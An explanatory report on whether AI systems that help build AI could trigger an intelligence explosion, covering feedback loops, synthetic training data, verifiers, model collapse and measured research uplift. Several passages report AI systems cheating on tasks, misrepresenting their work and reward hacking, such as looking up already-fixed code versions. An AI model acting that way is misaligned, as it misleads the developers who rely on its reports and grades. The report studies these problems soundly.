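# Would AI systems that help train AI make an intelligence explosion faster, and which thresholds would matter?

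## What an intelligence explosion is and how AI systems take part in building AI

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up AI development so much that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. This definition comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models. The idea is about sixty years old, but for most of that time nobody knew how to build the machines it described. It has become a practical question because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them.

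### Good's argument and the premise it lacks

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

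Good's argument is missing a step, because each machine could design a better successor without the improvements ever amounting to much. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called the assumption Good needed the "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also showed how it might fail. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

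Whether AI progress becomes explosive depends on how long each improvement takes as well as how large it is. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent and takes a year to build, capability grows at a steady 10 per cent a year, which is not an explosion. For growth to speed up, each improvement has to make the next one quicker. Chalmers quotes a numerical example from 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers points out that physical limits would end the process long before infinity. The example also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of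 design work. If each one took twice as much work as the one before, every doubling would take two years, even with faster designers.

Whether proportionality holds in practice is partly an empirical question, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it does. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues (2022) that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, and intelligence does not seem to have grown in proportion.

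The chess result is a fair warning against inferring intelligence from hardware growth. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because it depends on the scale used to measure chess strength. Chalmers had already conceded that an argument that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. A linear gain in chess strength therefore doesn't show how much faster a better AI programmer would find the next improvement in AI.

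Chalmers also showed that the argument works without a general notion of intelligence, as long as some capacity, such as programming ability, helps to create systems with more of that capacity. In current versions of the argument, this capacity is the ability to do AI research. Economists have turned Good's missing premise into a condition that data could in principle test, namely that better AI speeds up discovery by more than the growing difficulty of discovery slows it down.

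### How companies build a frontier model

AI research, which here includes engineering, is the work of making better AI systems. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, that work begins with pretraining. Developers collect large amounts of text, including books, web pages and source code, and train a neural network to predict how a sequence continues. The training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. AI systems contribute to the code that carries out the run and, less directly, to the text used in it. Sunehag (2026) notes in *From Grind to Grasp* that developers select code from public repositories for pretraining. The paper also notes that the code-hosting site GitHub reported 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, as people and coding agents increasingly worked together.

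Post-training turns the text predictor into a system that can carry out tasks. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a verifier decides which are correct, and training adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. The verifier may be a program that runs tests or another model. AI systems therefore produce the data at this stage and often grade it too. They also help people build the practice tasks, which are in high demand. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments. Sunehag warns that a grading model can miss faults in the work as a whole, in which case the next model learns from a flawed grade.

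Before release, developers evaluate the model's abilities and safety. In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, OpenAI reports that it uses code-executing agents in training, evaluating and securing future models. Before the public gets access, the company's staff already use a new model to work on its successor.

Researchers run many small-scale experiments to test changes to the network or the training method, and only the changes that look promising go into the expensive final run. AI systems write and launch many of these experiments, and at Google they also help with technical design and research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. But people still have to step in. Chan and colleagues also report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they did,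 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 could not complete some debugging tasks that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

Each activity uses computing power, or compute. Training compute goes into the final training run, experiment compute into the trials that precede it, and inference compute into running finished models, including models that act as researchers. An AI agent that proposes and tests a new training method uses inference compute for its reasoning and experiment compute for the test. A company with a fixed stock of chips could therefore use so many to run AI researchers that none are left for the researchers' experiments.

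Better methods get more capability from the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures this with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The paper gives the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. This figure is a rough guide to progress at the frontier, because it measures text prediction at the level of a seven-year-old model and leaves out gains in more practical skills, some of which come from post-training.

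Training efficiency also differs from runtime efficiency, which concerns how much compute a model needs to run once it is trained. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts both as software progress, along with new capabilities that are hard to express as savings. When training becomes more efficient, a developer can train a model of the same quality with less compute, or a better model with the same compute. Better runtime efficiency lets more copies of a model run at once on the same chips.

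### Three feedback loops

Better AI can lead to still better AI by three routes, and they run at very different speeds.

In the software loop, AI systems find an improvement to data, algorithms or code, the improvement yields a more capable or cheaper system, and that system helps find the next one. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the company can run twice as many as soon as it installs the change, without building a factory first. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this loop for that reason, and they call an explosion from software advances alone "software-driven". Forethought isolates the loop with a thought experiment that holds the stock of hardware constant. In reality the stock would probably keep growing, so an explosion may be somewhat more likely than the thought experiment implies.

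The hardware loop is slower. AI systems can help design better chips, which then train and run better AI systems, but manufacturing the chips and building the data centres takes years. This loop is also the most familiar of the three, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. According to Chan and colleagues, AI may differ from earlier tools in how much of the work it can take over. A chip-design tool helps an engineer with part of the job, whereas AI systems are replacing people in a growing part of the whole research process.

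In the remaining loop, more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. The money arrives only after customers adopt the product, and the chips it buys are subject to the same construction delays. The loop still matters to the software argument because Cunningham and colleagues include it as a way to relieve shortages of compute and data that might otherwise stall progress. The potential size of the hardware and revenue loops mostly affects the pace of progress after full automation, the point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research at least as well and as cheaply as people.

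Even the software loop takes time. Training a new model takes months, though developers can keep improving an existing one through post-training in the meantime. Chan and colleagues list such long processes as one of four frictions, along with diminishing returns as the easy discoveries run out, limits on compute and data, and tasks that are hard to automate. They consider the evidence that the loop could overcome these frictions preliminary and mixed.

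### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Much of the public argument about these loops uses the term "recursive self-improvement", often without people noticing that they mean different things by it. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, sorted the uses in a note about the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement is already routine by the loosest of these definitions, but Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet happened by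 theirs.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies begins to compound. The distinction matters because autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other. An AI system might build its successor unaided but take as long as people did, and people could keep making every decision while their tools made each year's progress larger than the last.

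Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes a stricter test. Over several generations, each successor must make an improvement comparable to the last one with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger improvement with the same resources. The test measures each improvement against the system that produced it rather than a fixed benchmark, because an old target can become easy to reach while the next improvement gets harder.

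Progress can speed up in calendar time and still fail this test, because the human work an improvement needs may fall while the machine work rises. Suppose a company's researchers supply 100 hours of work a day and its chips supply 200,000 chip-hours. An improvement that needs 1,000 researcher-hours and 1 million chip-hours takes at least ten days, because the human part takes ten days and the machine part takes five. With a better AI assistant, the next improvement needs 400 researcher-hours and 1.2 million chip-hours, so it can arrive in six days even though it needs more machine work. If the improvement after that needs only 100 researcher-hours but 1.4 million chip-hours, progress slows again, because the human part takes one day but the machine part takes seven.

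To apply Sunehag's test to a real company, an outsider would need to know how much human and machine work went into each comparable advance, but companies publish little of this information. Cunningham and colleagues consider the division of research spending among staff, data, experiments and inference one of the biggest unknowns in the subject. For now, the test is more useful as a reminder that faster releases alone do not prove that AI systems are getting better at improving AI.

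In the rest of this report, "recursive self-improvement" means AI systems contributing in any way to making better AI systems, at any speed and with any degree of autonomy. "Self-sustaining acceleration", the narrower notion that Cunningham and colleagues prefer, means progress that keeps speeding up even though human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay constant. "Intelligence explosion" is used as Chan and colleagues use it, to mean years of progress compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use that phrase for something more extreme, capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration could be too gradual to count as an explosion for a long while. A sudden explosion could also come from a single large gain in research labour and then fade as discoveries became harder to find.

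## AI systems as producers of training data

The software loop needs data as well as code. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all the examples that language models learned from, but models now produce a growing share, called synthetic data. In the loop, each model could make better data for its successor with little human work. But it is not obvious that a model can learn anything new from its own output, or that a gain achieved once can be repeated with the model's successor.

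### How models make training data

The simplest method is to let a model try a task many times and train it on the attempts that work. For a programming problem that comes with tests, the developer might sample 64 programs from the model, run the tests on each and train the model on the ones that pass. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, drew on interviews with 18 people in the industry and found that companies reuse successful attempts in this way. One good attempt per task is enough, so the method suits developers who have not yet built the infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning.

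Reinforcement learning also makes use of failed attempts. The standard example is *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and later published in *Nature*. The model it describes trained on mathematics and coding problems without anyone showing it which reasoning steps to follow. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

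The training method scores each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for all attempts at the same problem, and dividing by the standard deviation. If 3 of 64 attempts succeed, the average is about 0.05 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so each success scores about +4.5 and each failure about −0.2. Training then makes the three successful lines of reasoning much more likely and the 61 others slightly less likely. If all 64 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

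Nature Asia reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version with the purest form of this training, scored 77.9 per cent on a mathematics benchmark. DeepSeek-R1, which had an additional stage under human supervision, scored 79.8 per cent. Neither had improved much on some software engineering tasks, and the developers concluded that they needed a better reward process.

Developers can train a smaller model on the output of a stronger one, called the teacher, in a process known as distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models based on the open models Qwen and Llama and released them, according to the abstract of *DeepSeek-R1*. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities while using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. That 3 per cent doesn't include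 the compute used to train the teacher. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't by itself produce a higher one. It would contribute to an intelligence explosion mainly by letting a company run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips.

When a program can't test the result and another model has to grade it, developers usually give that model a written list of criteria. *Agent World Model* (2026) combined both methods. Code compared a database before and after an agent worked on it, and a language model used the comparison when judging the result. Even in programming, tests measure only part of what makes an answer good. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same tests even though some are much better designed.

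Reinforcement learning requires a supply of tasks, each consisting of an instruction and a grader. The environment determines what actions the model can take and what happens when it takes them. An environment might be a copy of the Airbnb website, and a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on given dates. According to Barber and Denain, specialist firms typically charge between $200 and $2,000 per task, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

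Models have begun to write training environments as well. *Agent World Model* generated 1,000 environments automatically, while two existing benchmarks for the same kind of agent contain three and five. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Scale-SWE in which one agent builds the environment, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. In CLI-Gym, a system for training on command-line work, agents break working environments on purpose to generate errors for training.

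### Models that set their own problems

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model plant and repair software bugs. The researchers, most of them at Meta, started with a 32-billion-parameter coding model not yet trained with reinforcement learning. They gave it real code repositories that were ready to run, but no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests.

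In one role, the model explores a repository, works out how to test it, and damages the code, for example by deleting a large piece or undoing an old change. It also removes or weakens the tests that would expose the damage. Automatic checks then verify that tests that used to pass now fail, and that every file the model changed contributes to the failure. In its other role, the model receives the broken repository and the missing tests, and must write a repair that passes them.

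A valid bug earns the bug-planting role a reward of 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed. A bug that the model repairs in 10 per cent of attempts earns 0.82, and one that it repairs half the time earns 0.1. The reward is −0.8 if all or none of the attempts succeed, and −1 if the bug is invalid.

The model's success rate at fixing real software issues rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. A comparison model trained on the same repositories with human-written bug descriptions and tests scored lower throughout. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, and the self-taught model had seen no such descriptions in this training, so it had learned more than the format of its own exercises.

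Some follow-up experiments complicate the result. When the researchers asked the model to introduce bugs without telling it how, it made trivial one-line edits and learned least from them. The better bugs came from strategies that the researchers had written into the instructions. Removing the reward for well-judged difficulty made almost no difference. Training on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs did worse than letting the model keep making new ones, so a steady supply of new bugs seems to have mattered more than tuning their difficulty. Because the experiment began with a model that had had no reinforcement learning, it shows that self-made problems can replace human-made ones early in training. A model that had already had reinforcement learning might gain much less.

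*SWE-growth* (2026) reintroduces some human data, using a bug-planting model that learns from issues human developers have already resolved. A frozen teacher model attempts each planted bug with the same budget as the student.

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes whole environments. It reads a passage from a collection of 15,000 mathematical and scientific documents, writes a small game in Python with its own rules and scoring, and adds a hint. The same model then plays the game with and without the hint. In one example, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65. The designer's reward is higher when the gap between the two scores is large, because a large gap indicates a game just beyond the player's present ability. A hint makes little difference if the game is impossible or easy. The full reward also favours games that the player wins between 40 and 60 per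 cent of the time.

The average score of a 30-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3. The best comparison model, trained on 400 hand-engineered environments, reached 53.0. The gains were uneven, at 18.3 points on generated mathematical puzzles, 5.4 on graduate-level science questions and about 1 on competition mathematics. Some skill carried over from the games to other subjects, but most of the improvement was in puzzles that resemble the games.

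### Why the verifier limits the loop

A model can learn from its own output because its best attempts are better than its typical ones. If a model solves a certain kind of task in 5 per cent of attempts, the chance that 64 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 per cent, which leaves about a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. A model that nearly always fails can therefore supply correct answers for its own training, provided that there is a way to identify them.

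Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones. If the model solves tasks 5 per cent of the time, 10,000 attempts yield 500 correct answers and 95 accepted errors, so about 84 per cent of the accepted answers are right. On harder tasks, which the model solves only 1 per cent of the time, the same number of attempts yields 100 correct answers and 99 accepted errors, so only about half of the training data is right. At a solve rate of 0.1 per cent, about nine in ten accepted answers are wrong.

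In general, with a solve rate *p* and a false-acceptance rate *f*, the share of accepted answers that are correct is *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If the solve rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent, the false-acceptance rate has to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent to keep that share at 84 per cent. A verifier that was good enough for one generation of tasks may therefore be too weak for the next, harder one. This matters in practice because Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a solve rate of 2 per cent, a verifier with a 1 per cent false-acceptance rate would produce training data in which about a third of the answers are wrong.

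A second check would help much more if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. If two independent checks each passed 1 per cent of wrong answers, only one wrong answer in 10,000 would pass both, and 99 per cent of the accepted answers would be right even at a 1 per cent solve rate. But a wrong answer that passes one check may well pass the other, especially if both checkers are language models with similar training.

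The calculation also overstates the verifier's reliability by treating its errors as random. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward. If one wrong answer in a hundred gets through because of a loophole in the tests, training makes the model use the loophole more often, and that share rises above 1 per cent. This is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain found that people in the industry consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. One researcher mentioned models that look up a later version of the repository, where the bug is already fixed. Wei and colleagues guarded against such tricks by erasing the repository's history and restoring the original test files before grading each repair.

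Better models could help by writing better tests. In SPADE, the model already writes the scoring code along with the game. However, it could build its own misunderstandings into the score, and checking that the program runs would not detect them. For human-made tasks too, the people Barber and Denain interviewed described quality control as a bigger obstacle than finding experts.

### Whether human text is running out

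Much of the interest in synthetic data comes from an expected shortage of human data. Villalobos and colleagues projected in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that developers would be training on roughly the entire stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Chan and colleagues write that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. They add that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them.

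A shortage of text need not stop progress, because better methods can extract more from the same text. In support of this, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ho and others, which found that most algorithmic progress in language models had come from such methods. Ho now calls that finding weak evidence, since small changes to the statistical fit could reverse it. Pretraining also accounts for a smaller share of progress than it once did. Many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, which needs tasks more than text.

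The shortage also does not show that synthetic data can fill the gap. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested the most ambitious version of that idea. One model generated sequences by searching over computer programs, and was rewarded for sequences at the edge of what a second model could predict. The second model learned only from these sequences, yet its prediction error on natural data followed a predictable trend as compute increased. If this worked at scale, computing power alone would limit the supply of training data, but the researchers describe it as an initial proof of concept.

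Wei and colleagues doubt that a model can get far without outside material. They discuss *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a model proposes and solves its own tasks without external data. In the version they describe, the model gets feedback from running Python code. They argue that a person shut in with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language and still know nothing about what real software projects contain. No amount of practice with abstract programs would teach a model facts about history or chemistry either.

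### Whether algorithmic progress is mostly better data

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has driven most of the past progress in software. If so, AI systems that make data would be working on the most productive part of the loop. Qwen3 (2025) has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 (2023) but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's data, which is larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure. He described his evidence as "theoretically just vibes" and proposed an experiment that could settle the question by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

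Ho at Epoch AI finds the claim plausible because algorithms seem to have changed too little to explain the estimated rate of software progress. His best guess is that this progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that would be a reduction of about a millionfold, although the two models' designs are not very different. Better data could explain part of the reduction.

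A rival explanation is that much of what looks like steady invention came from spending more compute on a handful of older ideas. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from the research group MIT FutureTech, found that a few innovations save more compute the larger the training run. In one of its comparisons, which Ho reproduces, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to the 10²³ operations of a large model gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, but the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so the figure is uncertain. Ho thinks both explanations are partly right, and notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which fits the data explanation better.

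*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small version of Millidge's experiment. It combined public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from 2019 to 2025 data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 to the 2025 design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

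Multiplying these two factors gives 44, but the post's figure for both changes at once is a factor of 1.57 per year, or only about 15 over six years, so the two factors can't be treated as shares of a total. The runs were also tiny compared with frontier training runs. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, so careful data selection probably helps them more than it helps large ones. The experiment is the best direct evidence that data mattered more than model design in that period, at that scale and on fairly easy multiple-choice questions.

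### One-off gains and gains that repeat

An intelligence explosion depends less on how much data contributed in the past than on whether each new model can improve the data again. The 2019 dataset in the experiment consisted of about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers used a trained classifier to pick out pages that improve a model's performance. Most of the datasets were selections from the same public archive. A better model might select better pages, but it would choose from the same archive, and each round would leave less to gain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* acknowledges this limit, and it did not test synthetic data. The strongest evidence that data drives progress therefore comes from better selection, which has limited room to improve.

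AI systems could still make that improvement happen sooner. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom the post cites, observed that many past gains in pretraining data came from the sort of trial and error that automated researchers could do, in which they train models on different selections of data and keep the selection that works best. A thousand automated researchers might find in months what would have taken people years. Progress would be rapid for a while, and then the remaining gains would be small.

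Self-written tasks are a better candidate for repeated gains, since a stronger model can write harder tasks and begin to solve problems it used to fail. In the main SPADE run, the share of games that the model won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, and could therefore learn from, rose to about a third late in training. Larger models also gained more. Liu and colleagues report average improvements over the untrained model of 5.2 points at 4 billion parameters, 5.7 at 8 billion and 8.1 at 30 billion. With only three models from one family, this is weak evidence that better models write better training tasks for themselves.

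A proper test would have the improved model design the tasks for its successor, have that successor design the tasks for the next model, and check whether the gains persisted. Neither SPADE nor the bug-planting experiment did this. Wei and colleagues turned failed repairs into new bugs, but stopped after one round because further rounds were more likely to produce bugs that overlapped with existing ones.

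Millidge and Ho draw opposite conclusions from the industry's spending on data. Millidge takes the billions of dollars that companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and build environments as a sign that current models lack a general ability to learn. Covering every human skill by hand would be slow and expensive, so he moved his forecast for human-level AI later. Ho, at Epoch AI, says better reinforcement-learning environments alone might cause an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't know how far that could go.

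Their disagreement depends largely on who will write and check the tasks. As long as people do it, the supply of tasks grows only as fast as companies can hire and supervise them. If models can do it reliably, the supply grows with their ability and with the chips available to run them. In early 2026, companies were still paying people to do this work. One researcher Barber and Denain interviewed asked how to make sure that contractors weren't "just using LLMs", which suggests that buyers did not yet trust model-written tasks to be as good.

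### Model collapse

A model that learns from its own output may also get worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues described this decline, which they called model collapse. They trained a series of models, each on text that its predecessor had generated. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive and useless text.

For example, suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people, calculates the average and variance, and uses those two numbers to generate 100 imaginary people. The researcher then calculates the average and variance of the imaginary group, generates another 100 people from them, and keeps repeating the process. A sample varies slightly less around its own average than the population it came from, so the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent in each round. After 100 rounds, only about 37 per cent of the original variance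 is expected to remain, and very tall and very short people have almost disappeared.

The decline depends on discarding the real measurements. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers usually keep their old data and add to it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they showed that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its original level if the datasets accumulate. The tenth dataset makes up only a tenth of the pool, so its random errors add a hundredth as much to the squared error as those of the first, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches about 1.64.

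Neither result involved a verifier. A verifier adds information that the model didn't have by rejecting bad output, so collapse in the original sense is a poor guide to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. But a milder form of the problem persists, because a verifier can accept a task as valid even if it is nearly the same as the last thousand. Liu and colleagues measured the effective number of different games as a share of all the games the model wrote. The share was 0.68 when the model had human documents as a source of ideas and fell to 0.04 without them, the equivalent of four distinct games in a hundred.

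This fix still requires human writing, but not much. The 15,000 documents in that experiment were enough to keep the games varied through a whole training run, whereas pretraining uses trillions of words. A shortage of new text would therefore hinder this kind of synthetic data much less than it hinders pretraining. It is unclear how long a model can keep drawing new tasks from the same human writing once it knows that writing well.

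### What it costs to generate data

Generating data uses inference compute that a company could otherwise use for experiments or customers. Writing the tasks takes far less compute than attempting them. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways of having a model write environments for agents that work at a computer's command line. Each used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments, or roughly 25,000 tokens per environment. In SPADE, the model attempted every game 64 times without the hint and another 16 times with it. Harder tasks need more compute, because a correct answer takes 20 attempts on average at a 5 per cent solve rate and 100 attempts at 1 per cent.

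Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of compute per task. Human-made tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, so if models wrote them for free, the combined cost of tasks and compute would fall by 8 to 45 per cent. This saving would be useful but far too small to transform the pace of progress. It would matter more that developers no longer needed to recruit and supervise ever more people to write tasks.

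A company can spread some of the expense of producing solutions over many models, because once a verifier has confirmed a solution, the company can train later models on it. Improvements in runtime efficiency also make each attempt cheaper. But reinforcement learning benefits less from stored solutions, because it learns from the current model's own attempts and needs new ones as the model changes.

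### Fields where feedback is slow

A program's tests may finish in seconds, while an experiment on living cells can take weeks, use up materials and give different results when repeated. A biology lab could run 64 experiments in parallel, but it would have to pay for all of them. If the measurement wrongly indicated success 5 per cent of the time, then at a 1 per cent solve rate only one in six apparent successes would be real. Chan and colleagues expect advances in biology to rely more on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. They think AI research is better placed because AI agents can change code, observe the result and identify which changes speed up their own work. Synthetic data could therefore accelerate AI research well before it helped much in biology.

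Even within AI research, some results can be checked much faster than others. An agent can find out within minutes whether a change makes a program run faster. It is much harder to check whether a new training method still works in a model a thousand times larger, and a company may be able to afford only a few attempts. Models can train on millions of quickly checked problems, but they will have far fewer verified examples of the judgement needed to decide what goes into a frontier training run.

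## How much AI systems already speed up AI research

AI companies publish a good deal about how much their own models help them, but most of it covers things that are easy to count, such as the share of code a model wrote. It is harder to measure how much more each researcher gets done or how much the company's total research effort has grown. It is hardest to establish whether AI progress as a whole is faster than it would have been without the models.

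AI systems can write most of a company's code while speeding up its research progress only slightly. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. An AI system takes over 80 per cent of the coding, which saves 9.6 hours, but checking its code takes 3. The same work now takes 33.4 hours, so output per person rises by about 20 per cent. Research effort rises by less, because it also depends on the compute available for experiments, which hasn't grown. If a third of research effort comes from staff, it rises by about 6 per cent. Progress speeds up by even less, perhaps 3 or 4 per cent, because some of it comes from larger training runs that would have happened anyway.

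Outsiders have little evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research beyond what the companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these releases "patchy" and finds that existing benchmarks can't provide the missing evidence.

### Code written by AI

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90 per cent or more, but those include scripts and experimental code, while the 80 per cent figure covers only code merged to production. The company thinks 80 per cent is an underestimate, because its records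 miss some of Claude's lines and the rest includes code that other programs generated automatically.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. For every 100 lines an engineer merged in 2024, there are now 800, and Claude wrote roughly 640 of them. That is far more code than engineers used to type themselves, so most of it must be code that nobody would have written before, or the same functions written at greater length.

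Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures quantity and not quality. Some of the additional work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic didn't save four years of labour, because it had been putting the job off and probably would never have assigned anyone to it for that long.

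All this code also needs checking, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic ran it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs. Many of the staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

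### Output per person

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers should exclude the optional work that inflates the code figures. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

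The best evidence of that tendency comes from a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 per cent longer when they used AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. The tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to 2026, but developers may well still misjudge how much AI helps them. Those in the trial thought a task took 0.8 times as long with AI when it really took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers were wrong by the same factor, their fourfold uplift would really be about 2.7-fold.

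METR tried to repeat the experiment with the tools of late 2025. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks, so the trial likely understated the gain. As the tools improve, it gets harder to find people willing to work without them, and a company running such a trial on its own researchers would face the same difficulty.

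Surveys avoid this difficulty but depend on people's impressions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of technical workers, published by METR in May 2026, in which people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's researchers may have reported more because they had a stronger model, do work that suits AI better, or are more enthusiastic about AI. The surveys can't separate these explanations.

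### How much work companies hand to agents

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a prototype index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI system does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

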